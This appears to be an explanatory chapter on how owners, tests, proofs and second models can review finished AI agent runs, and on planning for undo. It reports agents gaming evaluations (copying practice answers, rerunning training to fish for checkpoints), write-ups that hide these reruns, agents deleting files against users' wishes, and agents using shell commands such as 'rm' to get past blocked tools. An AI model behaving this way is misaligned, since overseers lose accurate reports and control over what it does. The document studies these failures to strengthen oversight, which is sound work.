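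## Can people judge a finished run from its record?

Approval screens cover one action at a time. When a run finishes, the owner has to decide whether to accept all of it, usually from the result and a trace of about 300 steps.

Checking only the result is unreliable. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a 2026 survey of AI systems that do research, recounts an experiment by Wang and Wang in which people saw a coding agent's visible output but not its code. With their feedback, the agent never fully completed a task. Many different bugs can produce the same visible fault, so the agent could not locate the problem from comments on the output.

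The trace contains the missing evidence, but reading all of it is slow and a summary can hide the error. Most participants in the first of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found Magentic-UI's trace wordy or repetitive.

Even a full trace can be hard to interpret. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), human annotators judged from traces whether agents had actually verified their work. Their agreement had a kappa of only 0.29, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A line such as "Checked the totals against the bank records" is therefore weak evidence of verification unless the trace also shows which figures the agent compared.

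### Three studies of one agent's traces

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues recruited 12 people for each study, all employees of a large technology company who knew about agents. In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes from a website, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

Ten of the twelve completed attempts at the aquarium task ended with a wrong answer. Most often, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. This happened to six participants. Three of them noticed, but none of those three reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents pay a different price. Only two people noticed that assumption, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching.

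Five of ten attempts at the recipe task and one of nine at the pizza task also failed. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three items added to the cart, but the cart contained only two. These figures measure what people and the agent achieved together, not how often people caught errors, because some participants noticed a problem but could not get the agent to fix it.

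The second study asked people to judge finished runs using three presentations that were shorter than the full trace, which was still available. A flowchart showed the main actions. A text with citations explained the answer and linked phrases to screenshots. The third, a "specification", listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

| Presentation | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average time on wrong answers |
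|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 427 s |
| Text with citations | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 294 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 542 s |

The specification did best, but each presentation was tested on different tasks, so the specification's tasks may have been easier to judge. People who used the specification also opened the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations, and this extra reading may explain some of its advantage.

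The third study was better controlled. Twelve new people each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and the researchers balanced the tasks between two interfaces. One interface showed the ordinary trace, and the other added a list of requirements and assumptions, with links to highlighted passages and screenshots in the trace. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web.

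| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Effect size g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (about −1.5 to 0.1) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer, from 1 to 7 | 5.0 | 4.7 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

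The effect size g is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. The researchers count 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. On that scale, the interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain. The interval for time includes the possibility of no saving. The interval for the rise in confidence when people accepted wrong answers only just excludes zero, and that result is based on 11 judgements with each interface.

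The published averages also imply that people rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. Tossing a coin would catch about as many, although it would also reject half of the right answers. Accuracy was higher with the new interface only because people rejected none of the right answers, compared with two when they used the ordinary trace.

With the ordinary trace, people were 1.4 points more confident when they accepted a right answer than when they accepted a wrong one, but that gap disappeared with the new interface. If the same happened at work, managers could no longer use reviewers' confidence to choose which accepted results to check again.

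### Why wrong answers get through

People accepted some wrong answers because they trusted a process that looked reasonable, but such a process can still go wrong in its details. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent found the right website but never scrolled down to the appetizer section, even though its heading was already visible.

The requirements list may have made this worse by showing a green tick beside each requirement that the agent had recorded as met, even when the agent was wrong. The researchers wrote the list by hand but followed the agent's own account. They suspect that the ticks raised confidence, but the study cannot confirm this because it did not test the same list without ticks.

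Reviewers also tended to check whatever was easy to check. Many repeated the arithmetic or compared a screenshot with the text beside it, then missed an error elsewhere. For example, if the agent calculates a saving by multiplying an estimated ticket price by four visits, a wrong estimate makes the saving wrong even when the multiplication is correct.

Something the agent never looked for is even harder to notice, because a trace mainly lists what the agent did. In the third study, every participant thought the agent had not been thorough enough on at least one task. One said they could check particular facts but not whether the search was complete.

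Research on other kinds of AI advice has found a similar limit to what presentation can do. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. The presentation of the advice changed how often they followed it, but not how well they told good advice from bad. When they overrode the AI, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. A trace that only makes reviewers more suspicious could therefore make the final results worse.

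### When the write-up is true but misleading

Many reviewers start with the agent's closing report. Some reports contain false claims, as the search-limit example showed, but a report can also mislead by leaving something out. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two agents to invent a better way of training AI models and gave each 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips.

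Neither agent's method came close to the human-designed method that Epoch used for comparison. Both agents then reran nearly identical training runs, which made it more likely that a useless method would look good by chance. One agent, Fable 5, described the reruns in its transcript as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some measures. The other agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, did not mention them in its write-up.

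Suppose a useless method's score varies from run to run along a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points above the average. If an agent reports only that score, the number is accurate, but a reader who doesn't know about the other nine runs will take a lucky run as evidence that the method works.

Both write-ups also described their methods in detail while barely acknowledging the existing work behind them. Owen and Bye judge that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue" but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both. The reviewers had to look in the trace for relevant events that the write-ups omitted, because checking each sentence against the trace would not have been enough to expose this.

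The same thing could happen with the invoices if an agent rereads blurred scans until the amounts agree with the bank records and then reports that all 60 invoices match. The statement is true, but the match is no longer independent evidence that the amounts are right. The owner needs to know that the agent changed some readings after seeing the bank records. A trace should therefore list discarded attempts near the result, with their number and the agent's reason for choosing the final one.

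### Finding information faster

Better navigation can make such details quicker to find. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that shows an agent's activity, use of time, files and commands in separate views. Eight people answered 14 or 15 questions about each of two runs, using AgentGUI for one and an existing dashboard for the other. The runs had lasted 19 to 40 minutes.

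Participants took 38% less time per question with AgentGUI than with the dashboard (90 seconds versus 145, p = 0.023). The share of correct answers was also higher with AgentGUI, at 93% versus 80% (p = 0.031), although a low score of 50% with the dashboard contributed to that difference. The questions came with hints about where to look.

This is good evidence that the interface helps people look things up, but the test did not measure whether they could judge a run. In one run, for example, the agent had to improve the instructions another model would use to answer medical questions, and it broke the rules by copying the answers to the practice questions into those instructions. The score was 100% on the practice questions and 42% on the real test. Someone could quickly find the file and both scores without realising that the agent had cheated.

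A graph of the run can help people catch errors when the mistake changes the structure of the work. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned finished runs into graphs, with boxes for operations and lines showing how data moved between them. Users could open a box to see its inputs and outputs. Twenty people reviewed two or three runs each, with or without the graph, and recognised the error in 15 of 23 sessions with it and 7 of 23 without it.

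| Error | Recognised without the graph | Recognised with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| The agent accepted a fictional place in a CV as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Two groups of articles each went to the other's destination | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Non-fiction books were missing from their separate sheet | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Old customer reviews went into the spreadsheet again | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

The graph helped most with the misdirected articles, because it showed each group going to the wrong place. It showed the missing book sheet as a missing branch, so people could see the omission. It helped less with the CV, where the only clue was a place name. A graph can show a sensible sequence of steps without revealing a wrong fact inside one of them, which may explain why the flowchart in the second Magentic-UI study did poorly.

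Comparing different sources, such as the request and the result, also seemed to help. People recognised the error in 17 of the 23 sessions in which they did this, but in only 1 of the 10 in which they checked just the output. One participant accepted the CV screening because there were three CVs, three rows in the spreadsheet, and a row marked "fit". However, people chose their own methods, so those who compared sources may have been more careful anyway.

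Every run in this study contained an error, so the study could not measure how often reviewers reject correct runs. In addition, the errors with the articles and books began in the user's instructions, so a reviewer who checked the work only against those instructions could have approved it.

### When the reviewer's standard changes

Users sometimes change their idea of a correct result after the run. In the first Magentic-UI study, several people changed their goals once they saw partial or complete results. Some wanted extra items after seeing the menu, and others asked for a different format. One person asked for all the relevant recipes, received five of the six, and decided that this was "probably good enough".

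The aquarium task also had no single obvious standard for judging the result. Ticket prices varied by day, and the three people who noticed wanted to use the average price, the highest price or only weekend prices. The agent could ask about such choices in advance, and participants liked its clarifying questions, especially when it asked them together in one interruption. But neither the user nor the agent can foresee every choice that will matter.

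Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues named this problem "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). Their participants needed criteria to grade a model's outputs, but had to start grading to discover what those criteria were. One said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Participants added rules when they saw new kinds of bad output and reinterpreted old rules as they went. For example, some wanted to relax a rule that every name in a list had to be a proper noun, so that most would be enough.

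Standards can also change over longer periods. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analysed votes on unchanged AI models and found that the same voters became harsher over time. It attributes this to experience with better models, which raises their expectations. A falling approval rate could therefore mean that an agent has become worse or that its reviewers now expect more.

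One way to tell the difference is to have people judge the same item again. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) asked researchers to rate AI-generated ideas and an unchanged control idea in two rounds. It then subtracted each person's change in rating for the control idea from their later ratings of the AI's ideas. A team reviewing agents could similarly add an old, unchanged result to the work under review from time to time.

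Some review will remain useful even if an agent follows every instruction perfectly, because users may discover that they want something else. When reviewers adopt a new standard, they should write it down and apply it to work they have already accepted. If the owner decides at invoice 40 that delivery charges need their own column, the rows for the first 39 invoices need that change too.

### What to show first

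The Magentic-UI studies suggest putting assumptions near the top. Participants praised them, and some used them to find errors. One participant suggested listing the most important first. In the invoice run, "Used the invoice date to decide the month; using the payment date would move three invoices worth 2,150" should appear above a note about the spreadsheet's format. The owner can quickly decide which date to use, but might never notice the choice in a trace of 300 steps.

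An agent may have made more assumptions than it lists. Two participants in the third study suspected that details were missing when they saw few assumptions or none. Software could collect possible assumptions from default settings, unselected options and estimated values, instead of relying on the agent to report them. The Magentic-UI researchers wrote their lists by hand, so their results do not show how well automatically generated lists would work.

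The record should label missing information separately, as an approval screen should. The new Magentic-UI interface used a green tick for a requirement the agent had met, a red cross for one that the evidence contradicted, and a yellow question mark when the agent had not found enough information. One participant in the second study preferred the specification because it showed what the agent seemed unable to find. In the aquarium example, the note "Youth price not found; estimate used" would be much more useful than a total with no warning.

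Links from each requirement to the evidence should make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task without help. Each link should therefore lead to the exact invoice or price, not to the start of a long log or the agent's own claim. The third Magentic-UI study found that such links did not increase the catch rate, so the main reason to include them is to save time.

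### Judging before seeing the agent's answer

Another approach is to change the order of the review. A "cognitive forcing function" interrupts quick acceptance, for example by making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such methods in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) and found that the methods reduced overreliance more than explanations alone did. People tended to like and trust a design less when they performed better with it. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

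Later results have been mixed. *AI Watchdog* describes an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias caused by the AI's recommendations.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts on 214 people who reviewed AI-written plans and drafts. One group's prompt asked them to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another group's prompt asked what would happen if an important step changed or failed. A third group answered both prompts, and a fourth answered neither. Three of the five tasks contained a planted error.

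People prompted to look for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, but the difference was statistically reliable only when compared with the "what if" prompt, not with no prompt. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the odds of accurate feedback were lower with the assumptions prompt than with no prompt (odds ratio 0.45). These conflicting analyses do not support adding the prompt to every review. The prompts appeared after people had seen the draft and given a first verdict, so the experiment did not test judgements formed before seeing the draft.

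Committing to an answer first can create another bias. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions before seeing the AI's prediction. Across 206 disagreements involving 27 people, those who were more confident in their own answers were less likely to switch to the AI's (odds ratio 0.58), even after accounting for whether each answer was right. This helps when the person is right but can make a confident mistake harder to correct.

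There is still a good reason to hide an earlier verdict from the reviewer. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, a reviewer who could see automatic labels confirmed all the labels for a trace in one step in 67 of 90 cases. According to the paper, this setup favours agreement, so the confirmations don't show what the reviewer would have decided without seeing the labels.

Reviewers of a long run can't work out the full answer first without redoing the work, but the owner could make a few small judgements. Before opening the spreadsheet, they might count the scans, read five amounts and write down a rough estimate of the total. That estimate would be based on the invoices rather than on the agent's account of them. None of these experiments tested this on a finished agent run, and checking five invoices would miss most isolated errors. The method would work best for mistakes that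 affect many rows, such as including tax in every amount.

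## Which checks can be left to tests, proofs and other models?

Software can count rows and add up amounts no matter how many there are, and a second AI model can reread 60 scans while the owner does something else. But each kind of automatic check tests for something different, and a pass is useful only to someone who knows what was tested.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What is left for a person |
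|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule or sum | One stated relation holds in this data | Choosing the relation and dealing with failures |
| Test suite | A program gives the expected results in the cases someone wrote down | Deciding which cases matter, and judging whatever they leave out |
| Computer-checked proof | A precise statement follows from its definitions, in every case | Judging whether it is the statement people wanted |
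| Judgement by another model | A second model found no fault | Deciding contested points, and finding what both models missed |

Rules, tests and proofs only work on questions that someone has made precise. A model can assess vaguer ones, such as whether an email follows the owner's request, but its answer is a judgment that could be wrong.

### Rules and sums

Suppose invoice 23 shows 1,360 before tax, 340 in tax and 1,700 in total, and the agent records the total as 7,100. A rule that the first two amounts must add to the third catches the error at once. The spreadsheet's total will also be 5,400 higher than the bank payments. Swapping two neighbouring digits always changes a number by a multiple of 9, so a difference of 5,400 suggests that kind of error. Other rules can require 60 rows for 60 scans, dates within October, and no repeated invoice numbers.

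Work can pass all of these rules and still be wrong. If the agent assigns an invoice to the wrong supplier, the sums are still correct. A spreadsheet of totals including tax also passes when the accountant wanted totals without tax, unless the owner has written a rule that names the correct column.

A rule must also use the right source. Comparing the total in the email with the total in the spreadsheet doesn't show whether either matches the scans, because the agent produced both figures. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which checks of a connection to an outside service passed by reusing saved responses instead of making a live request.

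Simple rules can catch mistakes that a capable model overlooks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. Astra set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it treated these failures as a key finding about the models. A rule that stopped the experiment when more than 2% of runs returned no answer would have exposed the faulty setup, but someone would have had to think of the rule beforehand.

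### Code that passes its tests

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for coding agents, uses such tests to grade solutions to real problems from open-source projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examines how closely those grades match the judgments of the projects' maintainers.

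Four maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the tests, and 47 changes written by people that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know which changes came from AI. They accepted 68% of the human changes and, depending on the model, between roughly a third and a half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. METR estimates that maintainers would not merge about half of the passing AI changes, even after allowing for inconsistency among reviewers.

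Some of the rejected changes worked but were wordy or ignored the project's standards, which the tests did not cover. Others broke other parts of the program or failed to fix the original problem. A failed test was more reliable than a passed one. The maintainers looked at 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem for which the tests had rejected a valid solution.

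The newest model in this study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may do better. The agents also had only one attempt each, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after comments. But METR told the maintainers not to reject changes for coming without tests, which favoured the AI.

Tests are weaker still if the agent has already seen them. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that scores on this benchmark increasingly reflect how much of it a model saw during training. A team that relies on tests to judge an agent's work should keep some of them hidden from the agent.

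Sun and colleagues designed cases that tests miss. The SilentSwap set in their benchmark, AgentMonBench, has 100 programs, each with a document describing what it should do. They used AI models to make five small changes to each program, so that it no longer matched its document. One change replaced exact matching of answers with a comparison of meaning, which alters what a score measures.

Every existing test still passed after each of the five changes, and after all five together. To confirm that each change altered the program's behavior, the researchers wrote a new test for it that passed on the original program and failed on the altered one. They also checked that none of the other four changes made that test fail.

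SilentSwap includes only changes that the tests missed, so it does not measure how often tests miss errors in ordinary work. A suitable test existed for all 500 changes, so the fault lay in the choice of tests, which depends on someone knowing which behaviour to test. This is a particular problem when an agent writes both the program and its tests, because the same misunderstanding can affect both. If the agent wrongly assumes that the accountant wants tax included, it will write a test that checks that tax is included.

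### What a checked proof leaves open

A proof can cover every possible case, which a test suite rarely can. Mathematicians can write a proof in the programming language Lean so that software checks every step.

In October 2026, OpenAI presented an AI-written proof, checked in Lean, that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical theory. Five outside experts reviewed it. According to *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

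To answer that question, Douglas and colleagues compared the definitions and the statement of the problem with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and checked that the Lean version agreed with the informal one. The theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The experts wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that the submission did not properly credit the earlier work behind the construction.

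Lean could not have found either fault, because it checks a proof against the statement it receives. It has no information about what physicists mean by "Yang–Mills theory" or whose ideas the proof uses.

When the experts released the rest of OpenAI's material, they marked each item as unassessed and listed the known problems. An agent's finished work could carry similar labels, such as "Sums checked, suppliers not checked".

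Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a simpler example of a wrong statement. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A straightforward Lean version leaves out "positive", which makes the statement false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any attempted proof, but it still accepts the statement as well-formed.

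A true statement that is weaker than the advertised one is more dangerous than a false one, because it can have a valid proof. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. Readers may assume that the code covers the main results, though OpenAI had not claimed this.

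Reading the statement can be a large job. An AI system from the company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional groups, known as sporadic groups. The best evidence that the statement is right is that the system proved it, since a mistake would probably have made it false. This evidence doesn't rule out a mistake that made the theorem easier to prove.

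Someone also has to run the checker. Anthropic asked the post's author to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His own computer ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a 96-core machine to check it on.

A valid proof of the right theorem can still leave experts without the understanding they wanted. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses an OpenAI proof that starts from his earlier work. He thought he might be able to check the calculations in an afternoon, but he could not see why anyone would have tried that approach or what else it might prove.

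### A second model as reviewer

A model can compare the email with the owner's request, so it might notice that "Totals only" rules out the sheet of individual invoices, which checking the sums would not reveal. In 2024, OpenAI trained an early model of this kind, CriticGPT, to point out bugs in code. Model reviewers now do well at some narrow jobs. Anthropic's, for example, blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands. Model reviewers are less good at spotting a subtle error in a large body of work.

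AgentMonBench measures this with three sets of 100 examples. In SilentSwap, a model has to find the five changes in each program. In SpecGAP, the researchers deleted 484 requirements from the programs' documents and left the programs unchanged. The model has to notice important behaviour that the document no longer specifies. FeedbackTrace uses real coding sessions in which the user later objected to one of the agent's decisions. The model sees the session up to that objection and has to identify the decision that the user should have confirmed. In one example, the agent's cleanup would delete data that the user needed to keep.

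Sun and colleagues also tested the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, a way of organising the evidence. Software that uses no AI model splits the record into pieces, notes where each came from, and joins pieces that belong to the same activity into a "behaviour". A behaviour in a trace consists of a demand, the agent's action and its response, while one in a program consists of a condition, an operation and a result. The software then groups related behaviours and links the groups. For a program, it selects the groups that match the task document and their direct neighbours, and shows them beside the relevant passages and code. The reviewing model then looks for discrepancies.

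In the invoice run, one behaviour might group together the owner's words "without tax", the step that added up the column including tax, and the agent's report that the totals were ready. In the full trace, the request and the mistake are about 280 steps apart.

The table gives scores without and with the graph for three of the eight models tested. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.3 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
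|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP: missing requirements identified | 0.456 → 0.505 | 0.481 → 0.526 | 0.328 → 0.331 |
| SilentSwap: changed lines located | 0.464 → 0.671 | 0.560 → 0.708 | 0.294 → 0.425 |
| SilentSwap: changes explained | 0.598 → 0.598 | 0.678 → 0.710 | 0.223 → 0.268 |
| FeedbackTrace: evidence found | 0.550 → 0.610 | 0.510 → 0.570 | 0.480 → 0.600 |

The SpecGAP score is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's findings that match a deleted requirement and the share of deleted requirements it found, with half credit for partial matches. The score for locating lines is the average overlap between the lines the model named and those that had changed, with no credit for naming the wrong file or function. For explaining changes, a model scores 1 on a program if it fully explains all five changes, 0.5 if it fully explains four and 0 if it fully explains fewer. The FeedbackTrace score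 is the share of sessions in which the model cited at least one piece of evidence from the reference answer.

The gains were uneven. The graph helped GPT-5.6 Sol locate many more changed lines but did not improve its explanations. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was slightly worse at identifying missing requirements with the graph (0.372) than without it (0.376). Finding the right passage and understanding what is wrong with it seem to be separate skills, as they were for people using AgentGUI.

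Long records also make the task harder for models. Without the graph, three models found relevant evidence in an average of 67% of the shortest third of FeedbackTrace sessions but only 42% of the longest third. With the graph, the average for the longest third rose to 53%. All these scores probably understate what current models can do, because the researchers turned extended reasoning off or set it to low.

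The scores are little help in judging how often models raise false alarms. Neither SilentSwap score in the table penalises a model for reporting changes that never happened, and FeedbackTrace has no sessions without a decision worth raising. SpecGAP does penalise unmatched findings, but some of these may be real gaps that the researchers had not created. Even a low rate of false alarms can add up over a long run. Anthropic's reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, which would mean about one needless stop per run if it judged all 300 steps of the invoice work.

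Model reviewers may also lack the judgement the work requires. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. The models were doing the work rather than reviewing it, but a model that falls short of a standard may also fail to notice when another model does. An agent can misjudge its own work too, as GPT-6.2 Astra did when it mistook its faulty setup for a finding about other models.

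If a separate model checks the work, the agent doesn't have to grade itself, but the two may still make the same mistakes. Suppose six of the 60 invoice rows are wrong. A second model reads the scans without seeing the agent's spreadsheet, and software flags every row where the two readings differ. If this flags 80% of the wrong rows and 5% of the correct ones, the owner has to check seven or eight rows instead of 60, and about one wrong row goes unflagged.

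Now suppose that three of the six errors come from blurred scans, which both models misread in the same way. The comparison misses those three and catches 80% of the others, so between three and four errors remain. Asking the same model a third time would add little. A clearer scan or the bank record is better evidence because it does not depend on how a model reads the blur.

### What should go to the person

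A workable rule is to have software check whatever someone has stated precisely and a second model look for faults in the rest. A person reviews the specification, the contested assumptions and whatever those checks cannot settle.

For the invoices, the owner would first state that the accountant wants totals without tax and that the invoice date decides the month. The sum checks would run after every change, since they take almost no time, and the second model would read the scans once the spreadsheet was complete. The owner would then see the rows where the two readings differed, any sums that failed, and the illegible scan of invoice 41. They should also look at a small random sample of the rows that passed every check, because the checks don't show how many errors they miss.

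A person needs to settle a contested assumption even when nothing has gone wrong. Sun and colleagues added their graph to a review system for the coding agent Codex and tried it on five research tasks. One plan listed accuracy (the share of all answers that are right) and recall (the share of real cases found) as goals, without specifying which had priority. The system prompted the user to choose, and the user chose accuracy, a decision no test could have made. In all five tasks, Codex disclosed the main problem only when the review system was in place. However, five demonstrations cannot show how often the system would ask needless questions.

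A model's approval should not override a failed rule-based check. If the matched payments and the bank total differ by 340, the model may suggest that the bank charged a fee. The owner can look for that fee in the bank record, but the check still counts as failed until they find it.

The division can change as agents improve. Epoch AI now partly automates its basic charts because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first try. On the tasks that remained in Epoch's evaluation, the best models met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues count this as failure because a person still has to evaluate the output and fix each mistake. That person can't skip 65% of the review, because the score doesn't show where the mistakes are.

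## What can be undone, and how should that shape review?

Some errors will get past every check, and the harm they do depends on whether someone can reverse them. An owner who knows which steps are reversible can therefore spend less time checking those steps and more checking the rest.

### How each method of recovery works

Version control, which programmers use for code, records a new version of the tracked files each time someone commits a change. The owner can return the whole project to an earlier version, or reverse one change and keep the later ones. But version control can restore only the files it tracks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out that Git, the best-known system, doesn't track files outside the project folder or any that the user told it to ignore. Git also keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which an agent can delete.

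A snapshot covers everything in a chosen area, such as a folder or a disk, whether or not anyone thought to track it. But restoring it removes good changes along with bad ones. If the owner corrected ten supplier names after the snapshot, those corrections are lost. Restoring it also doesn't undo changes outside the chosen area. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that cleans up a remote database and writes a local report of what it did. Restoring the local files removes the report but leaves the database as the agent changed it.

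The agent can also work in a copy. Its edits don't affect the original unless the owner merges them. The owner reviews a diff between the copy and the original, then merges the changes or discards the copy. Discarding the copy can't undo an email the agent has sent or the exposure of a password it has read. If a colleague edits the original before the merge, someone has to reconcile the two versions.

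A database transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If the program crashes halfway through recording a payment, the database cancels the whole group. Once the program commits the transaction, other people can read the new data and act on it, and the database can no longer simply cancel the changes. A person rarely has time to review a transaction before it is committed, because an open transaction can block other users.

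A compensating action is a new action that offsets an old one, such as a refund or a correction email. It is often the only remedy once something has left the firm. It can correct a balance, but it can't undo everything that followed from the original action. An accountant who has read an email with the wrong totals, for example, may already have copied them into a tax return. A refund can also fail. The software has to save the old values before changing them, or nobody will know what to restore.

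Delayed sending holds an action for a fixed time, during which the owner can cancel it. If the mail program waits an hour before sending, an email cancelled within that hour never reaches the accountant, but the delay offers no protection after that.

### Which review each invoice step needs

Suppose the agent also marks matched invoices as paid in the bookkeeping program that a colleague uses to pay suppliers.

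| Step | Reversibility | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Read the scans and bank records | Nothing changes | Act and log |
| Fill in the spreadsheet and match payments | Reversible, from a snapshot | Act and log, then check in a batch |
| Mark invoices as paid | Reversible at a cost, because the colleague may skip a bill that the firm still owes | Check in a batch before the colleague's next round of payments |
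| Save a draft of the email | Reversible | Act and log |
| Send the email | Irreversible, though a correction may limit the damage | Stop first |

An action's class depends on its circumstances as well as its type. Edits to the spreadsheet can be undone only if a snapshot exists, and a draft in a shared folder is no longer private. Reading data is harmless only if the agent doesn't then send it elsewhere. Pasting bank records into an outside website, for example, discloses them permanently.

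The third row also sets a deadline for the batch check, which the owner has to do before someone else uses the result, no matter how many steps the agent has taken.

### Why undo depends on noticing the error

Let q be the chance that an action is wrong, and d the chance that someone notices while undo still works. If undoing the error costs R and a late discovery costs F, the expected loss per action is

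q × (d × R + (1 − d) × F)

Say the agent wrongly marks 1% of invoices as paid. Undoing this takes two minutes, but a late discovery leads to phone calls and fees equivalent to three hours. If the owner notices 90% of these errors in time, the expected loss is about 12 seconds per invoice, so a 30-second check would waste time. If the owner notices only 30%, the expected loss rises to 76 seconds, and the check is worthwhile even if it catches only half of the errors.

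Delay also makes a mistake harder to undo without losing good work. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warned that feedback on an agent's actions often comes late, after more work has built on the mistake. If the agent misreads an amount at step 100 and the owner notices at step 280, returning to the earlier snapshot discards 180 steps of mostly good work. A record of which results depend on that amount would let the owner undo only those results.

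The chance to undo an error eventually expires. Suppose a firm keeps each daily snapshot for 14 days and checks its books at the end of a 30-day month. If errors are equally likely on any day, then about half the time the firm will have deleted every snapshot from before the error by the time it checks. The firm should keep snapshots for longer than the longest gap between checks.

### What went wrong in 290 reports of file damage

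*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* is the first systematic study of how agents misuse the files they can reach. The researchers collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, leaving out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. GitHub issues made up 205 of the reports, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of software vulnerabilities. Of the 290, 158 described actual harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels.

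Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm was permanent, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% was easy to reverse. Most users (83%) noticed immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened. People are probably more likely to post about a wiped disk than about a file they restored in a minute, so these percentages describe public complaints rather than ordinary use.

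Some reports had more than one cause. The model contributed to 168 reports, usually by doing something the user did not want, such as deleting files when asked to archive them. The software around the model contributed to 218. In 77 of those, the agent got round a rule on its built-in tools by typing a shell command. For example, if the software blocks the tool for deleting files, the agent may still delete them with the command "rm".

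Of the 105 reports in which user review played a part, 31 involved prompts that showed a command without its effects. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script does, and even a careful reader could not tell from the prompt which files would change.

The researchers' remedy, YoloFS, is a file system that holds back all of the agent's changes until the end, when the user sees the net changes and accepts or discards them. It takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can go back if something looks wrong. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS can stop the agent and ask the user before the agent opens a sensitive file.

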